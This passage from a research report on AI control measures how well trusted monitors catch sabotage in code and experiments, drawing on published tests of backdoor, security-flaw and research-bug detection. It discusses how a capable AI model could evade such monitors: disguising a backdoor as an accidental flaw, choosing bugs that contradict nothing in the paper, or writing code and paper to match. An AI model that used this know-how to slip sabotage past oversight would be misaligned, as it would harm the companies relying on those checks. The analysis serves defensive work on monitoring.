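k = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)
```

Agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of a set of planted backdoors. If their misses were independent, both would catch 81% and both would miss 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, k is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. In that case, 4% of the backdoors get past both monitors, four times as many as the company would expect if it multiplied their miss rates.

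The untrusted model's developer often has the best evidence for trusting one of its older models, because it knows how it trained that model and has watched how it behaves. But the older model is likely to share the newer one's blind spots. The two may have the same base architecture, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also links to similar mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models that check their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. According to Zhou and colleagues, it shows that checking across families is particularly effective.

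A model from another company might therefore catch more, but the company using it would know less about its training and might have to send confidential code outside. The company doesn't need to trust the outside model's scores as much if that model is a second monitor that can only add changes to the audit queue. A dishonest outside model could waste audits, but it could not clear a change that the trusted model had flagged.

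## Catch rates for backdoors and security flaws

The 60% catch rate in the example of 10,000 weekly changes is invented. In published tests, catch rates range from about a third to nearly 100%, depending largely on the kind of harm. Planted code usually contains a capability that the product doesn't need, whereas an accidental security flaw is ordinary code with a missing check or a miscounted length. An AI model could use either to sabotage a company, because it could deliberately write a flaw that looks like a mistake.

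### Datadog's screen of every pull request

Datadog built its monitor to catch planted code. Lamb and colleagues describe a test set of hundreds of pull requests, which includes real attacks and simulated ones that staff wrote by hand or with language models. The simulated attacks include password theft, changes to the automated jobs that build the software, and small expansions of access rights. The set also contains harmless changes, some of which look risky at first glance. Datadog adds new examples every week.

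The monitor's accuracy on this set was above 99.3%, which mostly reflects how it treats harmless changes. Its balanced accuracy was lower, at just over 93.5%:

```
balanced accuracy = (catch rate + share of harmless changes cleared) / 2
```

This measure gives the malicious changes half the weight, however few there are, so a monitor that flagged nothing would get 50%.

Lamb and colleagues do not give a catch rate for the whole set, but the balanced accuracy of 93.5% implies that it was at least 87%. The catch rate was 87% (2 × 93.5% - 100%) if the monitor cleared every harmless change, and higher if it cleared fewer. At 87%, the monitor misses about one malicious change in eight, and an accuracy of 99.3% would mean that about 5% of the test set was malicious. In a set of 500 changes, that is about 27 malicious ones, so one more miss would lower the catch rate by almost four percentage points.

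Datadog's early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Over the next six months, the company reduced this to 0.03%. Staff listed common false alarms in the monitor's instructions, told it to ignore safe patterns such as demonstration code, and added hundreds of labelled changes to the data. For several months they also ran the monitor on live pull requests and judged every alert themselves. At nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, the lower rate reduces false alarms from about 1,000 a week to about three.

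A false-alarm rate of 0.03% is about one false alarm per 3,300 harmless changes, so it cannot come from a test set of a few hundred changes. It presumably comes from live use, where nobody knows how many malicious changes the monitor missed, so the two main figures probably come from different collections of code.

*From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes a newer version with two stages. An inexpensive model, often the best one from the previous generation, reads every change. If it finds anything suspicious, a stronger model investigates and can open other files, check the author's history and look up the packages the change relies on. On 690 test diffs, the second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%.

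An accuracy of 99.86% means the system made one error, which must be a malicious change it missed. The first stage probably missed it too, since its 97.4% accuracy means 18 errors, and 17 of those were false alarms. Changes that the cheaper model clears never reach the stronger one, so the first stage limits the whole system's catch rate. Datadog therefore made that stage flag changes more readily. It also added a conventional check for web addresses that imitate Datadog's own, because the cheaper model had been accepting them as genuine.

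No false alarms in fewer than 690 harmless diffs is a good result, but it would not be surprising even if the true false-alarm rate were 0.4%, which would mean about 40 false alarms a week at Datadog.

The first stage resembles trusted monitoring because an older model reads everything. In the second stage, a stronger model can clear a change before any person sees it, which is risky if that model might have a reason to protect the change's author. The stronger model also relies partly on data about the author, such as the age of the account, which was only seven days in one real attack. There would be no such clue if the author were a company's own AI.

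### Known attacks and new ones

Datadog's 2025 monitor flagged every malicious commit (a recorded change to a repository) connected with known compromises in the company's collection of malicious packages from npm, a public store of JavaScript code. This shows that a language model can recognise the usual methods. But the collection contains only attacks that people had already discovered, so it leaves out any subtle enough to escape notice. The model's training data may also have included public reports about these attacks. By 2026, the two-stage system caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages, which are also known cases and are much longer than most pull requests.

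Faults that get past human reviewers seem to be harder for models to catch too. In tests on ordinary bugs in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

Small test sets make the problem worse. Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse* introduces a detector for tampering with automated build jobs. The detector comes with 19 malicious and four harmless example diffs, all modelled on specific incidents. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all harmless changes would still have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the four harmless examples.

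Attacks that arrive after a monitor is in use provide better evidence. In February 2026, an attacker that presented itself as an AI agent opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories, with a command hidden in a file name. The monitor raised an alert 33 seconds later, according to the timeline in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper). But an automated job had already tried to run the command after 17 seconds. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded. Other restrictions kept the attacker away from the main code and from important passwords. A suspicion score can prevent harm only if the company holds back both the change and any job that would run the changed code until the monitor has finished.

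Desimone reports a similar success in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*. Desimone, who works at the search and security software company Elastic, built a tool that compares each new release of popular packages with the previous one and uses a language model to judge whether the changes are malicious. Three days later, it flagged a compromised release of Axios, one of the most widely used npm packages. The attack was so serious that Desimone at first thought the alert was a false alarm.

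These two cases show that language models can catch new attacks. They do not give a catch rate, because a company can only report the attacks it noticed. Both attacks also looked plainly malicious to anyone who read the code, and a capable model trying to hide a backdoor from its own company might leave fewer signs.

### The dispute over small models

In April 2026, there was a dispute about how well small models find accidental flaws. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96.

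AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, tested whether cheap models could find it too. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight of them the faulty function, with a note that the length of the data came from the network. All eight found the flaw, which is encouraging for trusted monitoring. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

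A reader then pointed out that one of these models also reported a flaw in the repaired function. Fort ran the flawed and repaired versions through six models, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three models reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their answers did not help distinguish the two. Only one model was right in all six runs.

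The models differed more clearly on a harder flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. One of the eight worked out the full chain of events, while another that had done well on the FreeBSD flaw called the code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts sometimes contained hints and that the results are an upper limit on what the models would find without help.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, repeated the exercise but gave the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including three of the leading ones at the time, eight times each. The models mostly missed both flaws when given the whole file and told only to find the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming a different problem. The models did much better when shown a single function, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed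 the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

Fort's *System Over Model* had already partly answered this objection. It describes a simple scanner that reads whole files. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters, then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

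| Test on the FreeBSD flaw | Runs that found it | False alarms on repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, single function | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| AISLE, whole file with the scanner | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Semgrep, single function | 22 of 32 | Not tested |
| Semgrep, whole file | 2 of 32 | Not tested |

The Semgrep rows count runs in which a model made the faulty function its main finding and explained part of how the flaw worked. A model that sees only one function can name it without finding the flaw. The rows leave out DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's text and tables give different results for it.

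The scanner caught the flaw somewhat less often but removed nearly all the false alarms, so the extra steps appear to have improved the models' judgement as well as making them more cautious. But the last column seems to count only reports of this flaw, so a run that reported something else in the repaired file would not be counted. The scanner's instructions were also tuned for memory errors, which include this flaw. Of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the scanner reliably caught only a handful.

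Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of findings remained after the model reviewed them. Fort ranked these by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including one that appears to be 26 years old. Trusted monitoring uses the same procedure of scoring, ranking and auditing, which made a weak and error-prone model useful here.

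Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. AISLE's product can switch between models, so AISLE benefits if customers believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells conventional scanning tools, and its main practical advice was to let such tools choose the code that a language model reads. Their results are still compatible. Cheap models can often recognise a flaw when someone points them to it, but they need help finding the right place to look and avoiding false alarms.

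### What a diff reveals and hides

A diff narrows the search much as an isolated function does, because it normally contains the harmful lines of a new change. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested how much this helps with accidental flaws. They collected 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into nine projects, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL. Nearly all were the original changes, with their unrelated edits left in. Eight AI reviewers received each diff with its description and could read the rest of the code. A reviewer got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw.

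| Reviewer | Flaws found | Estimated cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

A company that used GPT-5.6 sol to check code from its successor, GPT-6 sol, would have a catch rate about 20 percentage points lower than if it used GPT-6 sol as the reviewer. The newer model found 58 flaws that the older one missed, and missed only four that the older one caught. Strong and weak reviewers differed little on easy flaws. On flaws that few of the other reviewers found, the best four caught about half, while the other four caught between 5% and 19%. GPT-6 luna's low price makes it attractive for reviewing every change, but it would mostly catch flaws that other reviewers also find.

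In 68% of misses, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. This is less of a failure for a suspicion score, since the change could still rank high enough for an audit. But the reviewers also flagged the same files in roughly three-quarters of the changes after Yang and colleagues had added the repair. Some of those flags may concern other real flaws, so this is not a false positive rate, but it suggests that flagging the right file is weak evidence that the flaw is there.

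Reviewers found an average of 73.1% of memory errors but 51.5% of logic errors, in which the code does the wrong thing without corrupting memory. A login check that accepts a secret password is closer to a logic error, so 51.5% may be the better estimate of the catch rate for many backdoors.

A diff leaves out important context when a change is dangerous because of code that the change does not touch. Yang and colleagues found that the catch rate fell from 69.6% for flaws that required understanding one file to 38.5% for flaws that required understanding five or more. Access to the other files was not enough, because the reviewer also had to work out which ones mattered.

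*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper divide with CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 16 of the 24 changes where the evidence was in the files that the change touched, and in none of the seven where the evidence was elsewhere. It recommended blocking 24 of the 31 changes, eight of them for the wrong reason.

Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, which collects related code before it looks for flaws. They tested it on 12 changes that were dangerous because a necessary check was missing. Such flaws are especially hard to see in a diff because no line looks suspicious. Given only the diff, the reviewer blocked one of the 12 changes with GPT-5.5 and none with DeepSeek v4-pro. The full system blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek v4-pro. It also had a library of known flaw patterns, so the related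 code may not explain the whole gain.

Comparing a change with its description is of limited use because models also flag many descriptions that match the code. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), models caught an average of 86% of commits whose message did not match the code, but also flagged 36% of those whose message did match. Developers often write vague descriptions of harmless changes, so a mismatch is better used as one input to a suspicion score than as a reason to block a change.

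### Rates at realistic proportions

Chen and colleagues are among the few to measure both catch rates and false positive rates on whole pull requests. They built most of their 63 main test cases, which they call malicious, by reversing real security repairs or leaving part of the repair out. The faults therefore resemble accidental ones, and nobody designed them to escape a monitor. With GPT-5.5, the reviewer blocked 43 of the 63 cases and wrongly blocked 5 of 50 repaired changes. With DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 of the cases and wrongly blocked 4 of the repaired changes.

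Many tests of commit-level detection use an unrealistic mix of changes. For example, *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses 106 commits that introduced flaws and 135 that repaired them, whereas most commits in a real project do neither.

Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, measured the difference on more than a million commits from the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a video program. Linux had one flaw-introducing commit for every 217 others, and FFmpeg had one for every 17. They tested eight detectors, all classifiers trained for the task rather than general-purpose language models. They scored each detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks commits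 at random scores roughly the base rate.

On Linux, the average fell from 0.805 in the artificial test to 0.016 with all commits included. Some of this drop is expected, because random ranking would also fall, from about 0.53 to 0.005. But the detector that did best in the artificial test also scored 0.005 with all commits included, no better than chance. It had apparently learned to distinguish commits that introduce flaws from commits that repair them, which helps little when nearly all commits do neither.

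Labeling errors make these results less certain. Researchers usually find the commit that introduced a flaw by tracing back from its repair. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that two leading tracing tools had F1 scores of only 33% to 40%. Some commits that Nguyen and colleagues counted as safe must also contain undiscovered flaws. Both kinds of error would make good detectors look worse than they are.

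*MalTotal* (2026) reports a search for planted code in 120,000 public repositories. The detector flagged 1,553 of them, and human reviewers rejected 502 of those alerts, about a third, even though the detector had flagged only about 0.4% of harmless repositories. Many of the false alarms came from legitimate tools that do the same things as malicious ones, such as programs for controlling a computer remotely.

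Watching a program run can also keep false alarms low. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tests Lily, a tool that checks whether a program makes unusual requests to the operating system after a change. Lily ran 20 times on each of 432 harmless commits and raised false alarms in 17 of the 8,640 runs, or 0.2%. All 17 came from seven commits, which raised an alarm in about 12% of their runs, so running the tool again would clear most of the false alarms. A company could use a tool like this alongside a language model, since the two would probably make different mistakes.

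The table below shows what the measured rates would mean if one change in 1,000 were harmful. The Datadog figures combine the minimum catch rate from its test set with a false positive rate that probably comes from live use.

| Test | Kind of harm | Catch rate | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Planted, known and simulated attacks | At least 87% | 0.03% | At least 74% |
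| *MalTotal* | Planted, whole repositories | Not measured | 0.4% | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Mostly rebuilt from real repairs | 68% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek v4-pro | Mostly rebuilt from real repairs | 78% | 8% | 1.0% |
| Fort, single function | One accidental flaw | 100% | 67% | 0.15% |
| Fort, full scanner | One accidental flaw | 72% | 6% | 1.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Accidental, original changes | 33% to 78% | Not measured | Unknown |

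Verdicts with a false positive rate of 8% would flag about four times as many changes as the auditors can examine, so the company would again need scores to pick out the top 2%. In the two-curve model, the results from Chen and colleagues correspond to a d of about 1.8 with GPT-5.5 and 2.2 with DeepSeek v4-pro. At a 2% budget, the catch rates would be roughly 40% and 55% respectively, close to the invented figure of 60%. The same calculation gives about 99% for Datadog's monitor.

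The estimates of 40% and 55% could be too low, because the harmless changes in that test were repaired versions of dangerous ones, and most ordinary changes are easier to recognize as harmless. They could also be too high, because nobody had tried to disguise the flaws. In the backdoor game that Engels and colleagues ran, the strongest writers beat the weakest inspectors about half the time, even though the programs were short. For sabotage by a capable coding model, the rates for accidental flaws are probably a better starting point than Datadog's, since such a model would have good reason to make a backdoor look like a mistake.

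## Catch rates for errors in research code

The averaging function that leaves out failed tasks is ordinary code that is wrong only because the experiment should count those tasks. To find such a fault, a monitor needs a description of what the experiment should do. For published research, the paper provides that description, so in most tests, a model compares a paper with its code or looks for errors in the paper itself.

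### Mismatches between papers and their code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, collected 635 cases in which a paper and its code disagree about the scientific method. People who tried to reproduce the papers had reported 92 of these, either in a published reproduction study or in a complaint on GitHub, a website that hosts code. To find them, Baumgärtner and Gurevych used models to pick out likely reports from 10,636 GitHub complaints and 171 reproduction studies. They then checked the candidates by hand and used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to confirm them.

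GPT-5 created the other 543 mismatches by changing the code of 204 projects. Each change added 2.4 lines and removed 3.1 on average, usually in a single file. The real mismatches come mostly from computer science, while the inserted ones also cover fields such as physics and biology.

Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and listed every mismatch it could find between them. Another model judged whether the list included the known mismatch.

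| Model | Real mismatches found | Inserted mismatches found | Findings per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 3.3% | 5.2% | 4.2 |

The best result on real cases was 43 of 92 (46.7%), so the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 57%. GPT-5 Mini found five more real cases than the larger GPT-5. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this partly to its longer lists of reported mismatches, which gave it more chances to include the known one but somewhat reduced its precision. The five-case difference could also be due to chance.

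GPT-5's 70.0% catch rate on inserted mismatches is probably too high, because GPT-5 wrote them. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 14 percentage points on these but trailed it by about five points on real ones. A company could overestimate its trusted model's catch rate in the same way if that model writes the planted changes it is tested on. Inserted mismatches are still useful for choosing between monitors, because models that caught more of them also tended to catch more real ones (a correlation of 0.94 across the 22 models).

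### Omissions, long inputs and missing papers

The catch rate depended on the type of mismatch. The rates below combine real and inserted cases, and the examples are real.

| Type | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code omission: the code lacks a step in the paper | Each machine should train on several batches of data before reporting back, but the code stops after one | 70.1% | 70.1% | 62.7% |
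| Difference: the code does the step another way | A model's confidence should be the share of its answers that are correct, but the code gives full confidence if any answer is | 68.0% | 63.8% | 56.4% |
| Paper omission: the code has an important step that the paper lacks | The code rescales values inside a neural network, which the paper does not mention | 51.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% |

A model can look for the first two types by checking the code for each step the paper describes. To find paper omissions, it has to decide which details in the code matter, because code contains many that a paper doesn't need to mention. Paper omissions make up half of the real cases from reproduction studies and about a tenth of those from GitHub. GPT-5 found 30.0% of the reproduction-study cases and 54.8% of the GitHub cases.

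Long inputs also lowered the catch rate. GPT-5 found 77.5% of mismatches when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of its input, but 50.7% when some of it came after the first 131,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64.4% to 37.3%, even though the whole input fit in its context window.

When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper, the eight best models found an average of 20.8% of real mismatches, down from 39.9%. On inserted mismatches, the average fell by 16.3 points. The models could still find some mismatches because projects often include a summary of the paper, and because the models may have read the paper in training. Most of the leading models also did worst on papers from 2025, the newest in the collection. A monitor checking a company's unpublished experiments could not rely on having seen them in training.

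### Correct warnings about harmless mismatches

These projects also contain mismatches beyond the known ones, so Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 other findings by the models by hand, from 20 papers in fields they know well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 94.1% of its findings, GPT-5 in 85.7% and GPT-OSS 20B in 67.0%. The confirmed findings and the known mismatches, excluding minor ones, totaled 129. Each of the three models had found between 41% and 56% of them.

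This precision is much less useful to an auditor than it looks. The 20 papers had more than six mismatches each, so a model had many real ones to report. Mismatches can be innocent, such as when researchers simplify a description or update the code later. A monitor that flagged every project with a mismatch would have flagged all 20, without showing which ones needed an audit. These papers were in the collection because someone had already found a fault, so a typical paper may have fewer mismatches.

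Automated research has the same problem. *ScientistOne* (2026) introduces an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, and compares it with four others. The method described in the paper matched the code in 14 of 15 papers from the new system, which did best, but in only 5 of 15 from the worst system.

### Searching from both sides

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Dude* that a single model tends to list the claims in a paper and look for each one in the code, so it can overlook anything that appears only in the code. Their system, also called Dude, uses different agents to search in both directions. One agent extracts claims from the paper, and another looks for the matching code. Then one agent picks out important steps in the code, and another looks for them in the paper.

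Splitting the work finds more mismatches but also causes more false alarms, so Dude has two safeguards. The first is a negotiation. If the code agent has read too much into a vague claim, a paper agent describes the claim more exactly and the code agent checks again. The second is a filter that drops details that matter little to the paper. For example, storing numbers less precisely to save memory matters in a paper about saving memory but not in most others.

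The table shows results with GPT-5.4 on the 92 real mismatches. The false alarms are worked out from the published precision.

| Method | Mismatches found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 (58.7%) | 5 | 91.5% |
| One model told to search both ways | 59 (64.1%) | 11 | 84.3% |
| Several agents without the safeguards | 69 (75.0%) | 24 | 74.2% |
| Dude | 74 (80.4%) | 5 | 93.7% |

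Dude raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's catch rate from 52.2% to 75.0% and its precision from 84.2% to 93.2%. Across four models, the gain was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 points. Removing the filter from the GPT-5.4 version cut precision to 74.3%, and removing the negotiation cut the catch rate to 75.0%. Dude used only 7% more tokens than the single model, so a company could use it to get more from a monitor it already trusts with little extra compute.

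The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Under its instructions, Dude sorts claims into the same six categories that Baumgärtner and Gurevych used to describe their collection, so the system may suit these cases unusually well. The precision figures also exclude correct findings that were not among the 92, which makes them hard to compare with the hand-checked figures.

A second test used 20 recent papers from leading AI conferences. Dude reported 45 real mismatches and 3 false ones, while the single model reported 29 real and 3 false. The improvement seems to carry over to new papers, but the catch rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many mismatches the papers contain.

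### Errors visible in the paper

A model can find some research errors without seeing the code. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. A second pass removed findings that looked like false positives. The researchers checked 316 of the remaining findings and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also caught 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into their own papers.

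The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers, so a yes-or-no verdict would be useless for choosing which to audit. A rating of seriousness works better, since the checker found a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared. But the checker and human reviewers did not always agree on which mistakes were serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, with 62 in common.

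Newer models catch more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers. The best of twelve AI reviewers found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine learning papers, and most reviewers had false positive rates below 10%. Subtle errors were generally harder to find than blatant ones. Three leading models given the same instructions differed in catch rate by about 50 percentage points, which is a strong reason to test a monitor before relying on it.

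AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check how many of its other comments were correct.

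### What logs and code add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied faults in two automated research systems. Both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up their own, without saying so in the papers they wrote. They also favoured experiments with good results on the test data, which researchers should keep aside for a final check. When Luo and colleagues swapped the test results so that the worst of five candidates looked best, the rate at which one system picked that candidate rose from 0% to 49%.

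They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect four kinds of fault: unsuitable benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting. They tested it on 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty.

| What the model read | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The model did hardly better than guessing when it had only the paper. Logs and code helped most with data leaks, where the catch rate rose from 47% to 83% and the false positive rate fell from 56% to 22%. Leaks were rare, so Luo and colleagues inserted them into the code and changed the logs to match. They also told the model which kind of fault to look for. A saboteur would not leave such a clear record, so the catch rate for deliberate leaks would probably be lower than 83%.

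Good records can help people as well. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step and an audit agent that can search the record. The agent identified inserted errors with an F1 score of 96.5%. In a separate study, the proportion of reported findings that matched inserted errors was nine times as high among people who could use the agent as among those who had only the paper and code. The agent also found a real case in which the system had gained access to test data while developing a model.

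Comparing records helps less when the same error appears in all of them. Dong prepared 74 faulty reports of scientific results. In 49, the report, results file and log didn't all agree, and an automatic check that traced each number to its source caught every one. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, and the check caught none. An AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be correct, but eight of those flags identified real mistakes Dong had made when preparing the reports.

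Rerunning a program can expose a false number in a report, but not a research bug in the program itself, because the second run gives the same wrong result. Dong tested the auditor on such bugs with 81 defective and 150 correct programs, each written for one step of a scientific problem. The first version of the instructions began with the whole problem. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that one step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong reworded the task around the step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. If operators describe the purpose of a change badly, a monitor can therefore raise many false alarms.

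### Comparison with security flaws

The tests by Dong and by Luo and colleagues give both a catch rate and a false positive rate. The pull-request test by Chen and colleagues gives both rates for security faults. The two-curve model can put them on the same scale. The row for scientific programs uses a single reading with the reworded task.

| Test | Catch rate | False positive rate | d | Estimated catch rate at a 2% budget |
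|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Luo and colleagues, paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 1.3 | 23% |
| Dong, scientific programs | 61.7% | 19.8% | 1.1 | 18% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 68% | 10% | 1.8 | 40% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek v4-pro | 78% | 8% | 2.2 | 55% |

The estimated catch rates for research faults are at most about half those for security faults, but the tests also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash was older and weaker than both models that Chen and colleagues used. Some programs that Dong counted as defective may be correct, because the scientists' tests contain known errors. Both problems would make research faults look harder to catch than they are.

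The 46.7% from Baumgärtner and Gurevych does not belong in this table because it has no matching false positive rate. It is more comparable to the 33% to 78% that Yang and colleagues found for accidental security flaws, since both tests counted only descriptions of the right fault. But Yang and colleagues used newer models and pointed them to a specific diff, so we can't tell from the two results which kind of fault is harder to find.

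### Estimating the rate for deliberate changes

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave models whole repositories, but a company that wants to catch sabotage of its experiments would have its monitor read diffs. Their catch rates probably underestimate what a diff monitor would catch, because a diff shows the monitor where to look and avoids very long inputs. This advantage disappears if the monitor has no independent description of the experiment. The drop to 20.8% without the paper suggests that a company should give its monitor the original research plan, written by a person, along with each diff.

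Their collection also leaves out ordinary bugs, where the code doesn't do what its programmer intended. Such bugs are common. *scicode-lint* (2026) introduces a tool that looks for known types of methodological bug. In 12 of 17 published projects, the tool found at least one bug that a second model confirmed. It was 97.7% accurate on specially written examples but only 62% accurate on published code. People may still be better at finding these faults. According to *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a 2025 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues found that AI-led teams did substantially worse at finding coding and data errors in social science research.

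Leaving out ordinary bugs could make the estimated catch rate too low or too high. Some of these bugs follow familiar patterns that a monitor can recognise without a paper. Others contradict nothing in the paper, and a model that wanted to spoil an experiment could choose one of those. For deliberate changes, this omission therefore makes the published catch rates more likely to be too high than too low.

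Most of the real mismatches were also honest ones that nobody had tried to hide. They were collected only because someone had noticed and reported them, so the least noticeable ones are missing. For both reasons, the 46.7% and Dude's 80.4% are too high as estimates of the catch rate for sabotage. An untrusted model that writes both the code and the paper can also describe the altered method accurately, as if it had been the plan all along, which leaves no mismatch for the monitor to find.

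## Why research bugs are harder to flag than backdoors

When a paper and its code agree, a monitor still has to judge whether the method suits the question. A monitor looking for a backdoor seldom needs to do this. The following diff changes a login check:

```diff
 def can_log_in(user, password):
-    return matches(password, user.saved_password)
+    return password == "heron-42" or matches(password, user.saved_password)
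```

The next diff changes an experiment that trains a classifier (a program that sorts cases into groups, such as healthy and ill) and then tests it on cases it has not seen:

```diff
-train, test = split(data)
-scaler = StandardScaler().fit(train)
+scaler = StandardScaler().fit(data)
+train, test = split(data)
```

A scaler puts measurements in different units on a common scale by subtracting each measurement's average and dividing by its spread. The old version computes the averages and spreads from the training data only. The new version also uses the test data, so a little information about the test reaches the classifier during training, which researchers call data leakage.

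### What a reader can conclude from each diff

A company can set a rule for its login page, before anyone proposes a change, that nobody gets into an account without that account's password. The new line breaks this rule for every user. A reader can see this without knowing what the product does, and only needs to check that the function controls logins to the real product. The company has to remove the line even if a programmer added it for testing and forgot about it.

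The scaler diff also breaks a textbook rule, and a small model can detect this. *scicode-lint*, a tool that looks for methodological bugs, asks a model with 8 billion parameters whether the code computes scaling statistics from data that includes the test cases. On human-labelled programs, it caught every leak of this general type, and 65% of its flags were correct. It did worse on code from published papers, where only 5 of its 21 most serious flags were correct. A reader of the scaler diff can therefore conclude that the experiment departs from good practice, but not that its result is wrong.

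Data leakage usually has a tiny effect on the result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and leaky versions of experiments on 2,047 datasets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets. The table shows the average rise in the classifier's AUC, a measure of ranking that researchers also use for monitors.

| Leak | Sharma (percentage points) | Roth (percentage points) |
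|---|---|---|
| Fitting the scaler on all the data | -0.01 | 0.5 or less |
| Using test labels to choose which measurements to keep | 1.9 | Near zero, but 1.8 with many measurements per case |
| Copying test cases into the training data | 1.5 | Over 7 in extreme cases |
| Choosing the model with the best test score | Not tested | 4.0 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | Not tested | 4.5 |

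The harm also depends on data that the diff does not show. Sharma tested a common technique that replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. Computing those averages from all the data raised the AUC by 5.9 points when each category had about two cases, but by 0.6 points when each had fifty. Both studies used tabular data and fairly simple classifiers, so the effects may differ in size for language models.

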